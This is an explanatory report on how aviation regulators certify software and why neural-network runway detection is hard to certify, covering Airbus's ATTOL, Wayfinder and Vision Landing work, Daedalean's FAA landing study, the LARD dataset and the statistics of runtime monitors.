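# Vision-based autonomous flight and its certification: Airbus ATTOL and Wayfinder, Reliable Robotics and Merlin Labs

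## How aircraft software is certified, and why neural networks do not fit

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway using onboard cameras and software that locates the runway from the images. Automatic landings in airline service normally rely on the instrument landing system (ILS), ground transmitters whose radio beams mark the approach path, but many runways do not have them. Airbus flew camera-guided take-offs and landings with a full-size airliner in its ATTOL project, and developers of pilotless aircraft are interested in the same ability. Regulators must approve any such system before it enters service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the EU.

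A landing system might use a neural network to locate the runway's four corners in a picture from a nose camera, then use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position on the approach. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures. Nobody can name the requirement behind any one of these weights, of which there are often millions, as an engineer can for a line of the hand-written code around which the approval rules developed.

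### From rules to a certificate

An applicant and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must satisfy, which the FAA records in a document called G-1. They then agree on the means of compliance, the tests, analyses and standards that the applicant will use to show that the design meets each rule. A second document, G-2, lists the means of compliance for each rule.

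Both documents are issue papers, which the regulator and applicant use to work through significant questions, especially new or disputed ones. According to the FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014), FAA staff state the issue and the agency's position, insert the applicant's reply (usually word for word) and finish with a conclusion that defines what the FAA will require. An applicant who proposes a new method usually needs an issue paper for it, while one who follows published guidance does not. If existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can also write special conditions, which are extra rules for that one project.

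The FAA already has published guidance for enhanced vision systems, which show the pilot an image from a camera or other sensor and leave the pilot to recognise what it shows. The agency's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2025), a catalogue of topics that may need special treatment on airliner projects, refers applicants to that guidance. Under the same list, applicants still need an issue paper for automatic landing with corrected satellite signals in the least demanding category of precision approach, even though that system does not have to recognise anything. A landing system that interprets images by itself will probably face at least as much scrutiny.

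Once the methods are settled, the applicant runs the tests and analyses and submits the evidence. If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for a new design or a supplemental type certificate (STC) for a major change to an already certified type. The STC is the usual route for companies that add automation to existing aircraft, as Reliable Robotics and Merlin Labs do.

### How rare a failure must be

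For airliners, the main rule here is that no single failure may be catastrophic, and every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on that rule, quantifies the phrase as on the order of one occurrence or fewer in 10⁹ flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The number applies to each failure condition separately, as an average over the operating life of all aircraft of the type.

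Smaller aircraft have looser targets, and the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) shows how they were derived. Single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds had roughly one fatal accident per 10⁴ flight hours in restricted visibility. About a tenth of those accidents were attributed to the aircraft's own systems, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA assumed ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the 10⁻⁵ equally among them, so each may occur at most once in 10⁶ hours. Heavier aircraft have fewer fatal accidents and therefore stricter targets. The target is 10⁻⁸ per hour for single-turbine aircraft above 6,000 pounds, a class that includes the Cessna Caravan, a utility turboprop common in light cargo work.

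| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Airliner: target per flight hour | Airliner: level | Caravan's class: target per flight hour | Caravan's class: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 10⁻⁵ | C |
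| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E | none | none |

The Caravan's column applies to primary systems and is only a starting point. The FAA adds that aircraft with many complex systems and considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions may need lower failure probabilities and higher assurance levels. A Caravan whose automation replaces the pilot could well be one of these aircraft.

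The letters are design assurance levels, which exist because a failure rate means little for software. A pump wears out at some average rate, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a malfunction whenever certain inputs trigger it. Engineers cannot find every such mistake by testing, because a complex system has too many states to try them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

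The same software can be assigned different levels depending on its job. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a small network that identifies which lamp is on a connector from its electrical behaviour. They put it at level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. Mistaking one lamp colour for another has no serious consequences, but if the network takes some other device for a lamp and the system drives current through it, a fire could start, which they class as catastrophic. By the same logic, a runway finder that cross-checks an attentive pilot might rate fairly low, while one that alone steers an aircraft close to the ground would be in the top row of the table.

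### What DO-178C demands of hand-written code

The levels take effect through DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, wrote it with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the equivalent document as ED-12C. Neither body makes law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, though an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) also allows alternatives, provided that they give equivalent software safety and that EASA approves them. This freedom is limited in practice, because an applicant with a novel method may spend years on it without knowing whether the regulator will accept it.

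DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. Fearnley and McGivern (2022), in *Software Certification*, count 71 objectives at level A and none at level E. They explain that because nobody can, in general, prove software free from error, certification relies on processes that the developer defines, the regulator approves and the developer then follows.

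A landing-gear warning shows how this works at level A. The system requirement is to warn the crew when the aircraft gets low with its wheels up. Engineers turn that into a high-level software requirement to sound the horn when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. Low-level requirements then fix the details, such as which height sensor to read and what to do when it drops out. The programmer writes code that implements the low-level requirements and nothing else. The team keeps records that let a reviewer trace any requirement to its code and back, which is called traceability. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs.

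Then the team measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. A line that no test reached points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that no requirement covers. Level A requires the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the horn, three tests are enough: low with the gear up (horn), low with the gear down (silence) and high with the gear up (silence). A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

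FAA reviewers follow a project by sampling these records, for instance by tracing one requirement all the way to its test results. The FAA's *Order 8110.49 Chg 1* (2011) sets out four reviews under the name Stages of Involvement (SOI):

1. SOI 1, planning, comes when most of the plans and standards exist. Reviewers judge whether a team that followed them would meet every objective that applies.
2. SOI 2, development, typically comes when at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete. Reviewers check that the code traces up through both layers of software requirements to the system requirements.
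3. SOI 3, verification, typically comes when at least half of the verification and test data are complete. Reviewers check that the tests will reach the necessary coverage of requirements and code.
4. SOI 4, final certification, comes after the last software build. Reviewers compare the finished product and its records with all the objectives, and the applicant has to deal with any open problems before approval.

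The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of this scheme to allow more flexibility. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) bases the number and scope of reviews on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the technology and the applicant's experience. Applicants still use the four names to describe how far a project has progressed.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

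The code that runs a neural network fits DO-178C fairly easily. It consists of simple loops that multiply, add and pass results on, and a developer can write requirements for those loops, trace them and test them. But the weights determine the behaviour that matters. DO-178C has a category for values that a program reads, called the parameter data item. A table of engine temperature limits fits this category well because an engineer can explain every entry. An engineer cannot explain a single weight in the same way, and changing it slightly may improve the network's results on some pictures and worsen them on others. According to Luettig and colleagues, the data takes the place of the low-level requirements, and a gap remains between what the requirements specify and what the network does.

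The top of the chain is also weak, because "runway" is hard to define. A definition based on a paved strip with a painted threshold and a number would fail when the paint wears off or snow covers it. It would also exclude grass runways, and it might not rule out a parallel taxiway, which can look much the same in low sun on a wet day. If someone could write a complete definition, a programmer could code it and the network would be unnecessary. Developers instead describe an operational design domain, meaning the airports, weather, light and approach angles in which the system should work, and gather pictures to match. Luettig and colleagues see no settled way to show that such a description is complete, and they warn of unstated assumptions.

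Structural coverage loses nearly all its value for neural networks. Hand-written code takes different branches for different inputs, so an untested branch reveals a gap in the tests. A typical image network puts every picture through the same operations in the same order. Its few comparisons, such as the common step that replaces negative results with zero, produce both outcomes many times within a single picture. A few images can therefore execute every line of the network's code, even if none of them shows a runway. Researchers have tried measuring coverage by counting active neurons, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not work as a substitute.

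Each test of a neural network also proves less than a test of conventional software. In the gear warning, heights of 300 and 310 feet pass through the same comparison, so a test at one height is good evidence about the other. A network's correct answer on one runway picture gives no comparable assurance about the next. Mathematical proof might fill the gap, and RTCA has a supplement to DO-178C for it, but current proof techniques suit only some kinds of network, and the computing they need rises steeply as networks grow. A more basic obstacle is that proving the network finds runways would require a formal definition of a runway.

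The most promising precedent is the certification of automatic landing, which already relies on probabilities, as Luettig and colleagues point out. European rules set a target probability of about one in a million for touching down less than 60 metres past the runway threshold. An applicant can support the case with 30 approaches on which instruments record the deviations, or with at least 46 successful ones where recording is impossible. By themselves, 46 successes in a row support a success rate of only about 95% (at 90% confidence). The rest of the evidence has to come from analysis based on models of wind, beam errors and the aircraft's response, and no one has a comparable model of everything a camera might see. A developer who relied on testing alone would need some 300 million failure-free landings to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per landing at 95% confidence, and the thousands of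 frames from one approach are too alike to count as separate trials.

### Determinism is a separate matter

Non-determinism is an obstacle to certifying a system that keeps learning in service, but not a runway finder whose developers fix the weights before approval. People often cite it as the problem with neural networks in general. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms and states that many AI technologies do not deliver the repeatable, deterministic results that current practice expects. Pages, in *Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ*, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and recommends that certification start with deterministic models trained offline. Developers have little choice but to fix the weights anyway, since a change to certified software triggers a new round of certification.

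A frozen network performs the same arithmetic every time, so it can give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image. Graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, so engineers have to control this. Luettig and colleagues also classify as non-determinism the case in which imperceptible noise in an image alters the output. But they define non-determinism as different results from the same input, and noise changes the input, so this case shows that the network is oversensitive to small changes, not that it is non-deterministic.

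A deterministic runway finder can make the same mistake every time it processes the same picture, and its developers may never learn of it until an aircraft encounters that picture on an approach. They can repeat their tests exactly, but they lack a reason to believe that the pictures they tested represent the ones they did not test. With hand-written code, much of that assurance comes from requirements and code that a person can read. EASA and a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have been working on guidance to provide a substitute for neural networks. But standards normally codify established practice, and Luettig and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" dilemma because a system needs certification before it flies, while the practices that a standard would be based on have to come from flying.

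## Airbus's camera-guided flights, from ATTOL to Vision Landing

Airbus began gaining flight experience with machine-learned vision in June 2018, when it launched the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project. The company wanted to know whether an airliner could handle all three phases using cameras and image recognition, without an ILS or any other ground transmitter. Airbus calls ATTOL a "rapid risk-reduction demonstrator", meaning a quick test of whether an idea works before the company commits to developing it.

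### ATTOL's take-offs and landings

The first automatic take-offs took place at Toulouse-Blagnac airport on 18 December 2019. According to Airbus (2020), a crew of two pilots and three engineers made eight in four and a half hours. The pilots lined up on the runway, engaged the autopilot while waiting for clearance, moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting and then monitored the aircraft. It accelerated along the centre line and raised its nose at the speed entered in the system. The cameras were presumably used for steering, since an aircraft can measure its speed and pitch without them.

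Landing is harder for a camera system, which has to find the runway from several kilometres away and work out the aircraft's height and distance. In April 2020, software from Wayfinder, a team at Airbus's Silicon Valley innovation centre Acubed, guided an A350-1000 to a fully automatic landing, according to Acubed's *The Role of Data Curation and Data Labeling in Vision-Based Machine Learning*. Airbus ended the ATTOL project that June. Airbus (2020) reported more than 500 test flights in total. About 450 of them gathered video for developing the algorithms, and six others tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings on each. Airbus did not describe the remaining flights, of which there were at least 40 or so, and the eight take-offs in December do not fit the pattern of five per flight, so the total number of automatic take-offs is uncertain.

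Airbus published no error rates with these totals. It also did not say how far from the centre line the aircraft touched down, how often the pilots took over or what the weather was like. Suppose all 30 landings succeeded without any help. A system that fails on a fraction *p* of landings has a (1 − *p*)³⁰ chance of completing 30 in a row. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, so 30 unaided successes would not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of almost one in ten. For larger numbers of landings, this upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of landings, so 300 unaided successes in a row would lower it to about 1% and 3,000 to about 0.1%.

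The calculation also treats the landings as independent trials. Five landings on one flight share much the same daylight and weather, and probably the same runway, so the evidence is weaker still. Engineers can also test the software by replaying approaches recorded on the 450 video flights, but Airbus used this footage to tune the algorithms, so good results on it are poor evidence of how they would perform on new footage.

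Airbus designed ATTOL to test feasibility, not reliability, so none of this counts against it. A few successful landings are enough to show that camera guidance can work on a full-size airliner.

### From a picture to a steering command

Paul Smith, Acubed's director of flight test, told test pilots and engineers in a talk that the software has to replace the pilot's eyes. It identifies reference points on the runway in the camera image and works out the aircraft's position from where they appear. It can then compare that position with the intended approach path, which normally descends at about three degrees, and calculate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the path and above or below it. An autopilot can follow these deviations much as it follows those from an ILS receiver. The process repeats with each new image.

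The software uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the image. An object's width in the image equals the camera's focal length (in pixels) times the object's real width, divided by its distance. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the near end of a 45-metre-wide runway 3 kilometres away appears 2,000 × 45 ÷ 3,000 = 30 pixels wide. If the network marks the edges one pixel too close together, the software computes a distance of 3,103 metres, and if it marks them one pixel too far apart, 2,903 metres, an error of about 100 metres either way. Placing the whole runway one pixel too far to the side shifts the computed position sideways by only 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 metres.

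Both errors shrink as the aircraft gets closer, and the range error shrinks much faster because it depends on the square of the distance:

| Distance | Runway width in the image | Range error per pixel of width | Sideways error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 30 pixels | about 100 m | 1.5 m |
| 1,000 m | 90 pixels | about 11 m | 0.5 m |
| 300 m | 300 pixels | about 1 m | 0.15 m |

A range error of 100 metres at 3 kilometres is less serious than it sounds because an approach path is defined mainly by angles, which a camera measures well. One pixel here is about 0.03 degrees. A bigger weakness is uncertainty about which way the camera is facing. If the software's estimate of the aircraft's heading is off by a tenth of a degree, the computed position shifts sideways by about 5 metres at 3 kilometres, more than it would from a three-pixel error by the network. The software can reduce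 this problem by also using the shape of the runway, since a runway seen from one side looks skewed in a way that turning the camera does not reproduce.

The method also depends on knowing the runway's real size. A 60-metre runway seen from 4 kilometres is also 30 pixels wide, so the software needs an up-to-date database of runway dimensions. When an audience member asked about changes at airports, Smith acknowledged that airports extend runways and that survey points move. He said every aircraft using the system would record data and send it to a server, which would continually update the stored data. Updating a table of runway dimensions would be routine, but retraining the network on the new pictures would mean certifying it again.

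### Wayfinder and the hundred airports

Airbus's Wayfinder group grew out of Vahana, the company's demonstrator for a pilotless electric air taxi, Avionics International reported. The engineers trained algorithms to spot a drone ahead and plan a path around it, and to recognise safe places to land. During Vahana's test flights the equipment only collected data. Airbus executives concluded that the technology could be useful across the company's products, and the new group worked on single-pilot airliners as well as air taxis. The Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, maintains that airliners need at least two pilots.

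After ATTOL, the team's stated aim became more specific. Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings* describes a system that would locate the runway as accurately as a Category I ILS, without ground equipment. Category I, the least demanding kind of ILS approach, typically brings an aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot must see the runway to continue. That accuracy would not by itself be enough for an automatic touchdown, and fog thick enough to hide the runway from a pilot will often hide it from an ordinary camera too.

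To train the network, Acubed fitted a Beechcraft Baron, a small twin-engine aircraft, with high-resolution cameras, a laser altimeter and a precise inertial unit that recorded the aircraft's true position. The first camera was aimed through the curved windscreen, which was good enough to prove the concept, but the engineers later rebuilt the nose with a flat window to get better images. The crews then had eight months to cover 100 US airports, with at least four approaches at each. They finished about a month early, after 81 days of flying. Smith said the intended mix was 60 by day, 20 at night and 20 at dusk.

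The aviation news outlet AIN reported in January 2024 that the collection had passed 100 airports and 5 million images. That averages about 50,000 images per airport, from perhaps as few as four approaches. If each approach counts as one trial, the survey is closer to several hundred trials than to 5 million.

Acubed picked airports that the Airbus A320 serves, including all those in the busiest class of US airspace, to test whether a sample can represent every airport. But the case for vision-based landing is strongest at remote airfields with no landing aids, and these may look very different from large American airports.

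Before any training, people or software must label the pictures. Wayfinder's engineers outline the runway, its threshold, its centre line and the painted aiming points, then store the pixel coordinates of the corners as the correct answer. They also tag each image with the time of day, weather and location, select a set that represents the conditions of interest, and check it for imbalances such as too few night approaches. Acubed warns that a well-trained network reproduces the errors in its labels. In the camera example, labels that consistently made a runway one pixel too wide would teach the network to place the aircraft about 100 metres too close at 3 kilometres. More training pictures with the same fault would not help. Labelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand is impractical, and people are inconsistent at it, so Acubed wanted to automate the work.

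Real flights cannot supply images of every condition. Smith's examples were a runway still wet from a rainstorm and one unevenly shaded by clouds. Acubed therefore generates synthetic images from the real ones, which also lets it add obstacles to a runway. It must show that the synthetic images are realistic enough, and Smith told AIN that the team was comparing them with real ones "in enough cases for a regulator to find acceptable". Such a comparison is only possible for conditions the aircraft has photographed, so a regulator would have to accept some extrapolation to those it has not, where synthetic images are most valuable.

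Stoschek (2025), in *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems*, described how the testing is meant to work. Real data cover the core of the operational design domain, and synthetic data fill in and extend that coverage. Engineers run the algorithm on very large numbers of cases, analyse the failures statistically, and then test the software in real time on the kind of computer an aircraft would carry, first in the laboratory and then in flight. Stoschek, who headed AI and autonomy at Acubed, labelled the charts of test results as example data to illustrate the principle, so they are not evidence of how well the system performs.

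Rare events are the hardest part of the plan. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* gives the example of an elephant on the runway, which has happened at an African airport, and says that a certifiable algorithm will need enough data on such cases. Statistical testing is weak here because a test set that matches the real world will contain almost no elephants. Engineers have to add such hazards deliberately, and will miss any they haven't thought of. Smith said that insects on the camera window, a more ordinary hazard, had caused few problems during the survey, but that the team would have to deal with them in future.

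Smith said the system would at first work alongside other landing systems as a "tertiary method" and more of a warning system, useful on a visual approach when the ILS is switched off or satellite navigation fails. At the time of the talk, it ran in real time on the aircraft with a rough engineering display. A display for pilots was to come next, followed by a connection to the autopilot. That connection had already been made on the A350 during ATTOL, but for a demonstration with test pilots on board, while the later work was meant to produce a system that could go into service.

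### DragonFly and Optimate

Airbus UpNext, the subsidiary that runs the company's demonstrators, next worked on what an airliner should do if its crew can no longer fly it. This project, DragonFly, began in November 2020. Airbus (2023) reported that during a simulated incapacitation an A350-1000 planned a new route that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted zones, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. The project also included automatic landing and taxiing aids, which were audible obstacle warnings, speed control and a guidance map. Airbus did not say how much of the landing guidance came from cameras. In the same announcement, it launched another project to prepare the "next generation" of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing, which suggests that it did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

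Optimate, DragonFly's successor, took place mostly on the ground. Airbus fitted an electric truck with an A350 cockpit, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and drove it around working airports as if it were an airliner. According to FlightGlobal (2025), the truck followed instructions from the tower at Toulouse, and its collision-avoidance software treated it as having the A350's 64.7-metre wingspan. The team found that GPS alone was not robust enough for locating an aircraft on the ground. An Optimate pilot told Aerospace America that taxiing requires positions accurate to the centimetre, whereas accuracy to within metres is enough to avoid collisions in the air. Airbus declined to give the magazine its test results from Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris or its measures of success.

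Optimate was supposed to end with an A350 flying an automated mission from gate to gate, but the schedule kept slipping. Airbus (2024) first planned automated taxiing with an A350-1000 for the last quarter of 2024. FlightGlobal reported that ground tests with the aircraft took place in March 2025 and that the flights, including a simulated diversion around bad weather, would begin in early 2026. The crew would still decide whether to accept a diversion. In June 2026 Airbus still described the gate-to-gate mission as a future step.

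By then the truck had logged more than 400 hours, the head of the project told Min (2026) in *Airbus at Vivatech*, and the team was starting to see which functions belonged in current and future aircraft. Comoglio (2026) reported in October, in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, that the project had concluded with 500 hours on the tarmac. Whether the A350 ever flew the gate-to-gate mission is unconfirmed. The truck's hours are evidence about taxiing, not about camera-guided landings.

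### Vision Landing and the road to certification

The landing work reappeared in public in June 2026, when Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Like Wayfinder's software, it analyses runway features in real time from onboard cameras. Airbus wants it to provide an additional, independent source of position, which could eventually allow automatic landings at airports without ground equipment or where satellite signals are unavailable. A fault or jamming that corrupts the satellite position would not affect the camera. But the camera method relies on stored runway data, and if the satellite system used the same faulty entry, they could both be wrong.

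Airbus describes the technology as "far from commercial certification". In *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*, Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at the company, also tells Wormald that certification is a long way off. He attributes the timescale more to the need for evidence of performance than to public opinion.

Airbus also announced in June 2026 that it had "refocused its primary development activities" for this research in an organisation in Europe. It is unclear where that leaves Wayfinder. In *A Decade in Flight*, written for Acubed's tenth anniversary, the centre's head, Victoria Coleman, describes a merger with Airbus's US research partnerships and a new role advising the company on AI. She mentions that Acubed had come to concentrate on automation to support airline pilots, among other things, but does not name Wayfinder. Neither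 her statement nor Airbus's announces that Wayfinder has closed. Acubed was still publicising flight work in July 2025, when its *Stories & News* listed a report on autonomous flight technology aboard a modified King Air, a twin turboprop, at the Oshkosh air show.

Airbus has been fairly concrete about what certifiable onboard AI requires of the computer, but much less so about what it requires of the network. Its engineers must work within strict limits on power and computing, "fully master the hardware behaviour" and have complete visibility of every line of code. The vision software must also be time-deterministic, meaning it always produces its output within a known time. Stoschek's list for the onboard computer adds long-term availability of parts, certifiability of the accelerator chips and programming tools, and quantisation, the rounding of a network's weights so that it runs on smaller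 hardware. Rounding can change the network's output slightly, so test results from a large laboratory computer do not fully apply to the version that flies.

These obstacles concern the code and the hardware, not the weights. Acubed's work on representative data, labels and synthetic images is meant to address the weights, but Airbus's June 2026 account gives no design assurance level or target failure rate for Vision Landing, and no means of compliance agreed with EASA. Gallas counted the certification requirements for AI among the "relative unknowns" that make the work difficult.

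## How developers propose to certify machine-learned vision

Developers of machine-learned vision want to trace requirements to data instead of code, an approach they call learning assurance. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision software for aircraft, set it out in 2020 as a "W-shaped" process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W goes down and up twice, first for the network trained in the laboratory and then for the version that runs on the aircraft.

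*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean, in a research project with the FAA, applied the process to a landing system for small aircraft.

### From a stated domain to a monitored flight

For a runway finder, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain. Daedalean's covered hard-surfaced runways between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles ahead (3.7 to 0.6 kilometres), in daylight, with at least 4 kilometres of visibility and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.
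2. They turn the domain into requirements for the data. One of Daedalean's says that the network must identify runways in images whose contrast lies within set limits, so the team has to collect images across that range. Ordinary software requirements, such as running the network in under 5 milliseconds, stay under DO-178C.
3. They collect and label pictures, then check that these cover the domain. One method divides the range of each parameter into intervals, which makes a grid of boxes, and counts the boxes that contain pictures. With ten intervals for each of three position parameters, Daedalean had pictures in about 700 of 1,000 boxes.
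4. They train several candidate networks, compare them on a validation set of pictures left out of training, and choose one.
5. They test the chosen network on a third set that the developers have never used. If the developers adjust the network after seeing the results, the test set has in effect become training data. Ideally a separate team builds this set from the written requirements, which also shows whether the requirements are clear.
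6. They freeze the weights and record where everything came from. Daedalean stores a digital fingerprint of each recording, dataset and network, so that a reviewer can trace a network back to the flights behind it.
7. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests there, because the conversion can change its output.
8. They add a monitor that checks each image in flight and withholds guidance if the image is unlike those the network was developed for. The test results do not apply to such images.

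The coverage check gets much harder as parameters are added. Six numbers describe an aircraft's position and orientation, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals would make a million boxes, about five for every real picture Daedalean had labelled. A grid also leaves out any factor that nobody thought to list. To look for such gaps, Daedalean's engineers blurred parts of each picture and measured how much the network's output changed. The network relied mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, which is reassuring, but Balduzzi and colleagues caution that this test cannot establish how the network will perform on new pictures.

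### The FAA–Daedalean landing study

Daedalean's system takes six 12-megapixel images a second from a single camera. One network finds the runway, and the software crops the image around it. A second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides. The engineers decided against using the four corners alone because trees can hide them, and a small error in one corner can greatly change the computed height. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the six numbers and the runway's stored width. A Kalman filter smooths the result by weighing each new estimate against a prediction from the aircraft's motion.

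The second network consists of four networks of the same design that started training from different random weights. Each one also estimates its own uncertainty, and the software raises the uncertainty estimate when the four disagree.

The team used more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. The table shows errors in the height of the vanishing point, where the runway's two sides would meet if extended in the image. If the uncertainty estimates were accurate, about 68% of errors would be smaller than the predicted standard deviation.

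| Pictures left out of training | Median error | 95th-percentile error | Errors within the predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames from approaches used in training | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 pixels | 15.9 pixels | 81% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.3 pixels | 6.4 pixels | 54% |
| Whole approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 pixels | 52.8 pixels | 23% |
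| Runways never used in training | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels | 23% |

These results come from a network partway through development, and Balduzzi and colleagues say it needed more work on unfamiliar runways. The median error there was ten times larger than on familiar approaches, and the network was far too confident.

The test flights were flown in Florida on 31 March 2021, in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff observing. The summary lists 18 approaches over two flights, but the appendix has plots for 20. On the first approach, to a runway used in training, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. The team assumed GPS was accurate only to about 10 metres, so small errors in the camera system cannot be detected by comparing it with GPS.

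At one unfamiliar airport, the system worked on two approaches, but on two others it could not determine the right runway because a parallel one was also in view. Its uncertainty was high both times, and it gave no guidance. While cruising, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. FAA pilots reported that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. On another approach, it underestimated height and distance because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong.

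Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. But they did not collect a separate test set and used validation images instead. The monitor for unfamiliar images was off during the flights, and neither the computer nor the flight software was built to certification standards. The images included too little bad weather, no desert and no runways wider than 50 metres.

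The study also shows how a statistical guarantee might work. If engineers measure the average error on *n* independent pictures drawn at random from the domain, the true average should lie within about 5.8*σ*/√*n* of the measured one, where *σ* is the spread of the errors, with about a one in 10⁸ chance of falling outside that margin. The example assumes a million test pictures, which would take 46 hours of flying to collect and 20 people about six weeks to label. With a cautious value of 5 for *σ*, the margin is 0.029 times the network's predicted standard deviation.

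However, the team found that errors in successive video frames were correlated for about 3 seconds, or 18 frames, so a million frames count as only about 56,000 independent ones and the margin is about four times wider. A bigger problem is that the guarantee covers the average error, while accidents come from rare, large errors. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, but the measured errors departed from it, mainly at the extremes. The team also left out one runway whose errors were strongly biased.

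### LARD, a public set of runway pictures

Outside researchers cannot repeat work like Daedalean's without the images it used. In 2022, French research groups, including the aerospace laboratory ONERA, which had contributed to ATTOL, looked for an openly available runway dataset and found none. They created LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) so that researchers could compare networks and practise certification methods on the shared problem of finding the runway in a single image. The first version covered airports with one runway and consisted mostly of synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, with some real footage.

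*LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the LARD dataset, with 115,259 synthetic images of about 980 runways at 260 airports. The new version adds airports with several runways, the situation in which Daedalean's system failed on two approaches. It also defines the domain more precisely, as a cone of approach paths up to 3 degrees to either side and between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees steep. The images come from five sources, including two flight simulators, so a developer can check whether a network trained on one source works on another or has learned quirks of that source's images.

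The runway coordinates used to label the dataset came from an open airport database and were often wrong by a few metres, and the image sources did not line up with one another. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an error of 3 metres spans two pixels at a distance of 3 kilometres, enough to matter for a network that measures the runway's width. The researchers corrected the coordinates separately for each image source.

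LARD is a research tool and could supply only a small part of the evidence for a certificate. The researchers started with the world's busiest airports, kept those with good imagery, and assumed ideal weather, so the dataset largely lacks remote airfields, fog and glare. They also trained a network on the new images and tried it on real cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, which is not in the dataset, but this was only a demonstration on one sunny landing.

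### Whether a monitor can make up for a weaker network

The danger of a vision error depends on whether it is detected. Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as major if a pilot is flying in clear daylight, and assign it level C. The same error could make an autonomous aircraft fly into the ground, so in that case they rate it catastrophic, assign it level A, and say the design needs an independent monitor. An error the monitor catches is only minor, provided the aircraft has another way to land.

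Developers hope a monitor will let them use a network that could not meet the target alone. If the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one landing in 10⁴, and the monitor misses one such error in 10⁴, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁸ undetected errors per landing. The testing also looks feasible, since about 30,000 failure-free landings would support the network's figure at 95% confidence, whereas testing the whole system would take about 300 million.

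Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate is valid only if the two fail independently, and fog or glare can cause both to fail. If half of the network's errors happen in glare, and the monitor misses one in ten of those, the rate of undetected errors is 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is 500 times the target, even if the monitor catches every error in other conditions.

The monitor's miss rate is also hard to measure. To support a figure of one miss in 10⁴ network errors, engineers would need to see the monitor catch about 30,000 errors without missing any. A network that makes one error in 10⁴ landings would need 300 million landings to produce that many. Engineers therefore have to create errors artificially, and these may not resemble the ones that occur in service.

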